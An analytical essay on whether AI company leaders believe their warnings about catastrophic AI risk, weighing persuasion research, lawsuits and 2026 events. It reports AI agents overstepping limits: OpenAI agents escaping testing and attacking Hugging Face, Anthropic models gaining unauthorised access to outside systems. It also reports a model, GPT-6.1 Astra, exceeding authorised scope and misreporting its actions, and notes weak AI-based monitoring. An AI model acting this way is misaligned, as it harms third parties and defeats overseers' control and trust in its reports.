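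Anthropic's warnings about AI are a slightly odd kind of admission, though, because the fault belongs to a technology that its rivals also sell, and Anthropic then presents itself as the careful exception. It is much as if a car maker said that cars were deadly and that its own engineers worried about this more than anyone else's.

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on admissions and warnings, but most concern ordinary products, court cases and health, so any conclusions drawn from them about AI companies are inferences.

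### Raising an objection and answering it

A two-sided message is a persuasive message that includes points against the speaker's own case. In a typical experiment, some participants read a one-sided argument, others read a version that also mentions opposing points, and the researchers compare how far each group agrees. Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, pooled these experiments in 1999 and found that the effect depended on whether the speaker refuted the opposing points. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (O'Keefe, 2002) reports that two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided messages when they refuted the objection they raised (a correlation, *r*, of 0.08 across 42 studies) and less persuasive when they did not (−0.05 across 65 studies).

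Both effects are small. If half of all participants end up agreeing, a correlation of 0.08 means about 54 in 100 agree after the two-sided message, compared with 46 in 100 after the one-sided message.

O'Keefe's 1999 analysis also separated advertisements from other messages, such as political arguments, and credibility from persuasion.

| Type of message | Objection answered | Objection only mentioned |
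|---|---|---|
| Not advertising | More credible and more persuasive | No more credible, and less persuasive |
| Advertising | No clear difference, but few studies | More credible, but no more persuasive |

An advertiser who merely mentions a fault gains credibility without gaining sales. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of two-sided advertising, which admits faults as well as claiming strengths, was more encouraging about the benefits, especially to the advertiser's credibility. But Kuster and Eisend write in *Immediate and Delayed Effects of Message Sidedness* that audiences tend to like a two-sided message less, even though they find its source more credible.

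O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, excluded Eisend's analysis because it counted several measurements from the same participants separately. They reanalysed O'Keefe's 107 studies together and found an average effect of almost exactly zero (−0.002), as expected from averaging his two opposite results. They also calculated that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find an effect anywhere from −0.28 to 0.27. A company therefore can't count on an admission to help, even if admissions help a little on average.

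Two statements from Anthropic differ in roughly the way O'Keefe's messages did. Amodei's September essay described a swarm of agents seizing the internet and proposed outside evaluators and a slower pace in response. A few days earlier, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, had warned of extinction and admitted that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If the experiments carry over, Amodei's statement should persuade slightly more people to trust Anthropic with the technology than saying nothing would, and Hubinger's should persuade slightly fewer. That is uncomfortable, since Hubinger's admission was arguably franker. The prediction also assumes that readers accept Amodei's answer, and Hubinger's admission gives them a reason to doubt it.

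### Stealing thunder

Trial lawyers have long advised clients to reveal damaging facts before the other side does, a tactic known as stealing thunder. Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested it in 1993 with students as mock jurors. Some never learned a damaging fact about the defendant, some learned it from the prosecutor, and some heard the defence lawyer reveal it before the prosecutor repeated it. The fact did less harm when the defence revealed it first, apparently because the students then found the defence more credible. A second experiment, with a civil trial, gave a similar result.

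Bob Fennis and Wolfgang Stroebe studied a situation closer to that of AI companies in *Softening the Blow* (2014). In three experiments, consumers judged a company less harshly when it disclosed bad news about itself than when a third party disclosed it. The benefit was greater for companies that already had a poor reputation.

In 2003 Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Williams found that the tactic stopped working when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the defence had used it on them. Critics who call AI warnings a marketing ploy are making a similar charge, as Altman did when he accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". If the courtroom result applies to AI companies, the charge could cancel the reputational benefit whether or not it is true.

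OpenAI offers a rough test, because it warned about cybersecurity risk seven months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. In December 2025 it said its coming models would probably pose a "high" risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' score on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest, had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the "high" level.

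The December warning only resembles stolen thunder, because OpenAI disclosed a general danger, whereas the mock jurors heard a particular damaging fact. The equivalent fact here was that OpenAI's own agents had escaped and broken into another company. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, so OpenAI could not have revealed it first. Disclosing an accident first therefore depends on good monitoring as well as candour.

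In October, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. This is a closer match because it concerned specific incidents. But Anthropic was about to sell shares and could hardly have kept the incidents secret, which may have reduced the credit it got for honesty.

### Fear and something to do about it

Kim Witte, another communication researcher, proposed in 1992 that people who receive a frightening message first judge whether the threat is serious and likely to affect them. If they think it is, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. People who think they can act try to control the danger, while those who think they can't try to control their fear, for example by denying the threat or dismissing whoever warned them.

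Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues tested this and other theories in a 2015 meta-analysis of fear appeals, which covered more than 27,000 participants. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was 0.43 when the message assured people that they could do something effective, and 0.21 when it did not. Witte was right that advice helps, but the analysis gave little support to the idea that fear without advice backfires.

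O'Keefe and Hoeken left this analysis out as well, because it compared fear appeals with a mixture of milder messages and no message. In the narrower set of 48 studies they used, a strong threat was a little more persuasive than a weak one (*r* = 0.10). Making the recommended action sound more effective had about twice that effect, as did making people feel more able to take it. These figures come from different sets of studies, and a new study of any of these effects could still find the opposite.

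In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies published an open letter that followed Witte's recipe closely, whether by design or not. They warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses," they wrote, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They also listed actions to take, which in the version OpenAI published include testing defences continuously, giving operators of critical infrastructure hands-on help with fixes, and sharing threat intelligence between governments and industry.

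Hospital administrators who read the August letter could at least ask somebody to patch the hospital's systems. The 22-word extinction statement of 2023 gave ordinary readers nothing they could do about the danger. On Witte's theory, some of them would have protected themselves from fear by deciding that the signatories were cranks or salesmen.

But researchers who study fear appeals usually measure whether people take the advice, not what they think of the person who gave it. A useful warning can still embarrass the person or company that issues it. Fox Business' *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks* reminded readers directly under the headline that one of OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face a month earlier. The signatories also recommended strengthening security tools with AI, which several of them sell.

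### Staff, customers and safety ratings

The best direct evidence that admitting danger protects a company's reputation comes from recruitment. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic within weeks. The investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. It also estimated that Anthropic kept 80% of recently hired staff, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

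These figures fit Amodei's claim that responsible practices win over job candidates, but they don't isolate the effect of his warnings. Anthropic was growing fast, its shares were rising in value, and many engineers liked its models. DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its staff while saying much less about danger. To separate the causes, a researcher would need to know why people turned down competing offers, or to vary what a job advertisement said about risk.

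Hiring people because they worry about AI can also hurt a company's reputation, since they may object in public when the company falls short. Coxon did so when he resigned, and more than 1,200 AI workers had already publicly asked for a slowdown plan. A company that had never claimed to put safety first would probably have fewer such employees.

There is less evidence about customers. In 2025 the venture firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in sales of language models to businesses, with 32% of the market to OpenAI's 25%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it is not neutral, but even Menlo attributed buyers' choices mainly to how well the models performed. Safety can still matter to a business such as a bank, which wants a model that won't leak account details or invent figures. Its managers may take a company's worry about extinction as a sign that it is careful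 about everyday risks too. This is plausible, but the sales figures can't confirm it.

Independent ratings show how closely AI companies' safety practices match their warnings. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for summer 2025, a panel of outside experts gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D. The order roughly follows how much each company had warned, which is some evidence that the companies acted on their warnings. But Elon Musk's xAI also got a D, although Musk began warning about AI before Anthropic was founded. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep superhuman AI under control. The grades are well over a year old, and the institute's co-founder Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic.

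More recent evidence on practice is less flattering. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law, SB 53, with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI denied this (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim*, 2026). SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish, so they can now be fined for breaking plans that once served mainly to reassure people.

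### When a warning becomes evidence

In negligence cases, American courts generally hold defendants responsible only for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. A company that has spent years predicting a kind of accident will struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws over the Hugging Face attack. The suit is not a negligence claim, but what OpenAI knew and said is still central to it.

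The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* points out that OpenAI itself had warned about cyberattacks by AI "for nearly a decade". The complaint does not call those warnings exaggerated, and the long record of them helps the state argue that OpenAI knew about the danger. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", mainly because, it says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight. It also dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction that obscures this simpler explanation.

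The statements the lawyers call misleading are OpenAI's assurances to the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The lawyers allege that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape for weeks, and learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), they also allege that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy it had cited in the December warning. OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

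These are allegations, and OpenAI may yet answer them well. According to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026), the company said it had improved safety since the summer. American courts generally don't accept safety improvements made after an accident as proof of fault, because that would discourage companies from making them, but no similar general rule covers warnings made before an accident.

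In O'Keefe's studies, speakers were more persuasive when they answered the objection they raised. An AI company usually answers by describing its safeguards, but a court can find that description false. The company could lower its legal risk by warning of danger without promising anything specific, but O'Keefe's results suggest that this would make the message less persuasive.

Keeping quiet would probably not have protected OpenAI much. Its researchers would still have measured how well its models could hack, and a prosecutor could have demanded the records, so the public warning mainly makes the evidence easier to find. In 2006 a federal judge found that American tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades, and she relied heavily on their internal documents. A company that privately knows of a danger and denies it is likely to fare worse than one that announces it.

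The penalties could be small or enormous, depending on how a court counts violations. Headwaters Wire reports that California seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion. California also wants an injunction, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

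General warnings are also a weak basis for a company to claim later that it gave notice. A warning can help a seller when the customer understands a specific risk and accepts it. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and it could not have learned from a general statement about cyberattacks when to expect one. Warnings about extinction also don't cover more ordinary dangers. Altman had been warning about the end of humanity for 11 years when Florida sued him and OpenAI in June 2026. The state alleged that they had failed to make ChatGPT's dangers clear to the public and had put children at great risk, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

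### Why do they continue?

Four days before California sued, four non-profits asked a San Francisco court to freeze development of the most advanced models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Their case opens with the companies' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman's 2015 blog post, Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". It also cites the statement about uninsurable catastrophes in Anthropic's prospectus, which securities law gave the company good reason to include.

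The plaintiffs accept the companies' account of the danger, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They reject the claim that careful companies should therefore build the technology, because they think the companies have no realistic plan for preventing harm. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they want the court to treat recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI as unlawful business practices. When that report appeared the next day, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response.

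Developers usually answer that someone less careful would otherwise take the lead. That argument may persuade voters more easily than judges, because a defendant can't normally excuse an unlawful act by showing that a competitor would have done it. But the plaintiffs must first show that building advanced AI is unlawful, and executives' fears alone aren't enough to show that.

Zuckerberg has mostly played down the danger, but that did not keep Meta out of the case. The plaintiffs found a passage in which he mentions the need to ensure that superintelligence "serves rather than endangers us". Silence gives a company already building frontier models only partial protection from this kind of suit, since plaintiffs can use its competitors' warnings as evidence of what the whole industry knew.

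Acting on the warnings also carries a legal risk. In September subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had broken competition law by coordinating a slowdown and had made the subscriptions less valuable (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)). The subscribers did not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A company that believes its warnings therefore runs less of this legal risk if it lobbies for a compulsory slowdown, or slows down alone as Anthropic did in November, than if it agrees with its rivals to slow down.

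## Do the people giving the warnings believe them?

A frightened executive who wants people to prepare for AI could give exactly the same warning as a calculating one who wants publicity, influence over the law or a reputation for honesty. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, so it is weak evidence of what the speaker believes. A costly signal is an act that requires a sacrifice someone who did not hold the belief would be unlikely to make.

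The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how such signals work in the job market. In his model, employers can infer from a degree that an applicant is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, because able people find degrees easier to get. If everybody found them equally hard, employers could learn nothing about ability from a degree, however hard it was. So in judging whether someone is sincere, the size of their sacrifice matters less than whether an insincere person would have made it too.

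### How far should a warning move a listener?

A public warning is weak evidence of sincerity if leaders who do not fear a catastrophe also have reason to give one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 of 200 heads of AI companies sincerely fear a catastrophe and 100 do not. If 90 of the sincere leaders warn the public, and 70 of the others do too because warnings are good publicity, then 90 of the 160 who warn are sincere. In this example, a warning raises the probability that a leader is sincere only from 50% to 56%.

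Now suppose that 40% of the sincere leaders among those 160 also do something expensive, and that 10% of the insincere ones do. That makes 36 sincere leaders and 7 insincere ones, so the probability that a leader who does it is sincere rises to 36 in 43, or about 84%.

The second result depends heavily on the factor of four, which is easy to overestimate. If the expensive act also brings in customers, insincere leaders might be half as likely to do it as sincere ones, and the probability would then be only 72%. Repeating the warning doesn't raise the probability much. Ten independent warnings would raise it to 92%, but ten warnings from one person aren't independent, because someone who finds that warnings benefit them will keep giving them.

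A leader can sincerely warn of disaster without expecting it. Amodei puts the chance of things going very badly at 25%, and he is sincere if he really thinks the danger is about that large.

### Worries voiced before there was anything to sell

Legg talked about extinction when DeepMind was about a year old and had no product. In a blog post in early 2015, ten months before he and Musk launched OpenAI, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He was then an investor in start-ups and had little to gain from saying so. Few insincere people would have bothered, so the post is better evidence of belief than anything he has said since ChatGPT made OpenAI famous.

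Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, also knew the founders early. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recall telling Altman and Musk that starting OpenAI seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to make AI systems ever larger. Yudkowsky and Soares think all three men made a terrible mistake, so they have no reason to flatter them. Their account shows that the founders had heard the argument that AI is dangerous long before they had products, but it doesn't show how much of that argument they accepted.

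Early statements also can't show what somebody believes now. Altman has since had more than ten years to change his mind, and a large financial incentive to do so.

### Private emails and court exhibits

Musk later sued OpenAI, and the lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. The email matches what Altman was saying in public, but it is weak evidence of his sincerity because Musk was known to fear AI and Altman was about to ask him for money.

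In January 2016, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman in response to a recent blog post by Scott Alexander, which argued that sharing powerful AI with everybody could be disastrous. Sutskever said it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, at least for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". So the founders privately took the danger seriously enough to plan for secrecy, while letting the public believe in an openness they valued partly because it attracted staff.

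In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk, then OpenAI's main donor, that the structure he wanted could let him become a dictator through AGI. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until its future was settled. Their willingness to risk his funding looks like evidence that they believed the warning, although they also had an ordinary reason not to want Musk in charge of the organisation they worked for. In his own notes from that year, another exhibit in the case, Brockman asked what would take him to $1 billion, and he apparently worried about an AI dictatorship and his own fortune in the same week.

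### Executives who play the danger down

In late 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely reasoned that if warnings of extinction served the technology industry, its leaders should be among the keenest to give them. He looked at what the heads of the world's most valuable technology companies had said, and found that Musk was the only current head who had explicitly said that AI threatened humanity's existence.

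The others mostly dismissed the idea. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped. Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release, so Huang evidently didn't need to frighten people to attract investors.

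Lovely's comparison is evidence against an industry-wide plot, which few serious critics allege. It is weaker evidence against a charge aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic, because their interests differ from Nvidia's. Nvidia sells chips to every developer and would lose orders in a slowdown, so Huang's reassurance is as convenient for him as a warning might be for Amodei. A large company also needs attention less than a new one does.

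Meta is a fairer comparison. It trains frontier models, competes for the same researchers and could have advertised itself with the same warnings, but Zuckerberg thought they were bad for business. In 2016 he said that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. Cade Metz writes in his book *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to get the impression that companies like Facebook would do harm by rushing into AI.

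### Researchers with no company to promote

Many people who earn nothing from Anthropic or OpenAI share the worry. Hinton, who left Google before he began warning the public, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission in 2023 and was one of the technology industry's least friendly regulators, put it at about 15% that year and described this as the optimistic view.

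Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Only about one in six of the researchers who received the survey answered it, and worried people may have been more likely to reply.

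This shows that informed people can hold the belief without being paid to, though it doesn't show what Altman or Amodei thinks. It should therefore change a listener's initial estimate of how likely a speaker is to believe the warning. Someone who starts at 80% instead of even odds reaches 84% on hearing the warning, even if the speaker has sacrificed nothing to support it. Independent researchers have their own reasons to exaggerate, such as grants and fame, but they don't have to consider Anthropic's share price.

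### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within the scope its users had authorised, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately.

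OpenAI gave up something valuable when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be a major improvement, particularly at handling tasks without human help. But it also notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before, so its customers already had plenty of new models to try. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

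A purely commercial company might well have done the same, because a model that oversteps its instructions and then misreports what it did is a bad product, whatever its makers believe about extinction. OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack and had strong reason to avoid another incident. The decision should probably be given a factor closer to two than to four.

OpenAI had already slowed down twice that summer, and these delays raise the same doubt. OpenAI writes in its account of the path to Astra that after the attack it paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities,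 and it expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security rules. OpenAI's agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, so it had good reason to fix its security even if nobody there expected AI to cause a catastrophe.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department had more serious consequences for the company. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) explains. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to end Anthropic's contract and label the company a security risk. On 26 February Amodei said he could not "in good conscience" agree, and in March Hegseth designated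 Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*. He estimated that hundreds of millions in revenue was at risk from defence work alone. Rao was trying to convince a judge that the designation did serious harm, so he had reason to choose high figures. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, but a federal appeals court upheld another by two votes to one in September.

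The refusal also made Anthropic popular. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States the day after the contract ended, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that more than a million people signed up each day in the following week. A cynic could say that Anthropic benefited from losing the contract.

But the order of events favours Anthropic. Hegseth made his threats before Amodei refused, and Amodei could not have known that the public would respond by downloading Claude. Many of the new users presumably paid nothing, while the lost business was with large organisations. Amodei might have thought that Hegseth was bluffing, since the government had never applied such a label to an American company. Even so, few executives who cared only about money would have taken the risk to keep two exceptions that,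 by Anthropic's account, had not yet hindered the military.

This is good evidence that Anthropic will accept losses for a principle, but the principles concerned surveillance and weapons, not extinction. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei used the word "existential" to describe the importance of using AI to defend democracies. He also boasted that Anthropic had been the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

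Another clash is even weaker evidence of belief. In June the administration ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company shut off access for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The reported reasons included a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and fears about Chinese access (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Anthropic didn't choose to lose these sales, so the loss can't count as evidence that it believes its warnings. The order does show that if a company exaggerates a model's power, the government may take the claim seriously and stop the company from selling the model.

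### A resignation and a reply

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching the early training of models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to be as careful.

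In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), a Wall Street Journal reporter who had interviewed Coxon said he had moved to Anthropic for its safety reputation and concluded within months that no company could do this work safely under competition. Coxon expected competitive pressure to eventually make Anthropic cut corners on safety, but he didn't accuse it of having done so already. According to Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives*, he also thought the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American laboratories to agree to control their pace. Amodei called for such an agreement four days later.

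Coxon wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next ten years at more than 10%, though Coxon's period ends in about four years. Hubinger added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

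Coxon lost money by leaving Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He kept shares in OpenAI, and a rival's embarrassment could in theory benefit that company, but he had attacked OpenAI at least as harshly, so there is little evidence that greed motivated his warning.

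Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, so they gave up less by posting. But they posted when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and an employee who owns shares would not normally choose that time to say publicly that the company had no plan for its most dangerous product.

### A blunder, a stunt or plain speech?

Many people saw Hubinger's post as either a "nightmare communications gaffe" or "a calculated dose of fear marketing", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The first reading implies that he meant it, if a gaffe is, as the journalist Michael Kinsley put it, when a politician tells the truth. *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, from the marketing site ContentGrip, treats the episode as a lesson in how Anthropic lost control of its own story, since Coxon and the Journal published on the same day and the company controlled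 neither.

It's hard to believe the whole thing was a stunt, because Anthropic would have had to persuade a young researcher to give up his shares, call the company irresponsible in front of more than 100 million people and ask his former colleagues to consider following him. It's much more plausible that nobody planned anything but the posts still advertised Anthropic's power. Kirsten Korosec of TechCrunch took roughly this view, according to 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese report on the site's discussion. She thought the researchers' fear could be real and still work as a display of capability. Her colleague Sean O'Kane replied that the recent escapes looked less like polished publicity than a sign that companies didn't fully understand their own models.

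The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* treats Hubinger's post as a candid statement by someone who thinks the race is a trap and continues anyway. This reading fits the facts best. He had little to gain by admitting that there was no plan, and the admission was more embarrassing than the estimate of a 10% risk. Anthropic could have used that estimate to argue for putting careful people in charge, but the argument is weak if those people say they don't know how to remove the risk.

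Coxon's huge audience is not evidence of his sincerity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views, and that Mrinank Sharma's, when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, got about one million. Sharma may have been as frightened as Coxon. Lichtenberg also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true.

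### If they believe it, why do they carry on?

The decision to build AI doesn't show whether the people running AI companies believe their own warnings. Some people who thought their work might kill everyone did stop, so the companies are run by those who chose to continue. Sincere leaders build because they think somebody worse would otherwise lead, and insincere ones do it for the money. How fast they go and whether they keep their promises are better evidence of what they believe.

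OpenAI wrote that on 28 August it restarted a large training run that it had paused until stricter safety requirements were in place. Nolan reports that OpenAI told journalists it had begun training a significantly more powerful model than Astra on the same date. This was apparently the same run. The caution was real, but the pause lasted weeks, and OpenAI then went back to building a more capable system than the one that had worried it.

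A safety promise is good evidence that a company believes its warnings only if the company keeps it when doing so becomes expensive. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause if its models became too capable for its safety measures. According to The Next Web, Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in that policy in February 2026, the same month that it defied the Pentagon. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone would not have helped anyone while competitors went ahead. He may be right, but that was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and got credit for it.

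In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. Less than a year later it dissolved the team responsible, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anywhere near that share.

Anthropic did slow down alone in November, when Amodei delayed the next model by at least six weeks. That partly restores the credibility it lost in February. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself, whereas its old policy would have tied any pause to meeting a safety standard.

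Anthropic's openness also has limits. Casar (2026), a member of Congress from Texas, wrote to Amodei in September that the company's answers about several cybersecurity incidents were "insufficient". He complained that it had withheld the logs he asked for and had not fully answered most of his questions, including how often its models had acted outside their authorised containers. Companies often withhold technical logs for legal and security reasons, but doing so is awkward for a company that says the public must hear about the danger.

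### Softer words for some audiences

Yudkowsky and Soares complain that Altman called AI the greatest threat to humanity in 2015 but left this out when he addressed Congress in 2023, listing concerns such as privacy, disinformation and children's safety. This is a little harsh, since Altman also told the senators that AI could "go quite wrong" and signed the extinction statement two weeks later. But he spoke more mildly to the people who could regulate him, just as Anthropic later wrote more mildly about extinction in its prospectus than its own researchers did online.

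Altman was vaguer in his warnings to senators than on his blog. He may have believed the warnings but softened them to avoid sounding mad, or he may not have believed them and worried that the senators would react in ways that cost his company money.

Comparing what executives say in public with what they say in private is more informative. If the warnings were mainly advertising, executives should sound more alarmed in public than among friends. Coxon reported the reverse. In a post quoted by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately. An employee of a leading AI company had similarly told Lovely that in very private conversations the concern was usually genuine. This is hearsay, and Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. But he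 had spent much longer at OpenAI, and it's difficult to see what he would gain by inventing it.

The evidence makes it likely that Amodei, Hassabis and many of their senior staff believe AI could cause a catastrophe. Altman is harder to judge. His early statements are strong evidence that he believed this too, but his warnings have since been stronger at some times and weaker at others, in ways that often suited OpenAI.

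### Convenient beliefs

People can also come to believe something partly because it suits them. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and it does not require lying.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues showed this in a negotiation experiment in the 1990s. Participants read the same papers from a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, played either the injured plaintiff or the defendant, and guessed what a judge had awarded. Although accurate guesses earned a bonus, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $14,500 higher than the defendants'. When people learned which side they were on only after reading the papers, they disagreed less and were far more likely to settle. Those who knew their side from the start had apparently read the evidence in their own favour without noticing.

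The heads of AI companies have similar incentives, but these don't extend to every part of the message. It is inconvenient for them to believe that their work may kill their own children, but convenient to believe that AI is coming whatever they do, that their rivals are reckless, and that their own company is unusually careful. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic sometimes seemed to suffer from "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help to justify pushing ahead. So executives may be more reliable about the danger than about who should be trusted to handle it.

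Even the size of the estimate can be convenient for an AI developer. A 25% chance of disaster is high enough to justify a company devoted to safety, but low enough to leave a good future worth racing for. Someone who put the chance at 95% would find it very hard to keep building AI. Nobody can show that convenience has influenced Amodei's figure, and he probably couldn't tell either.

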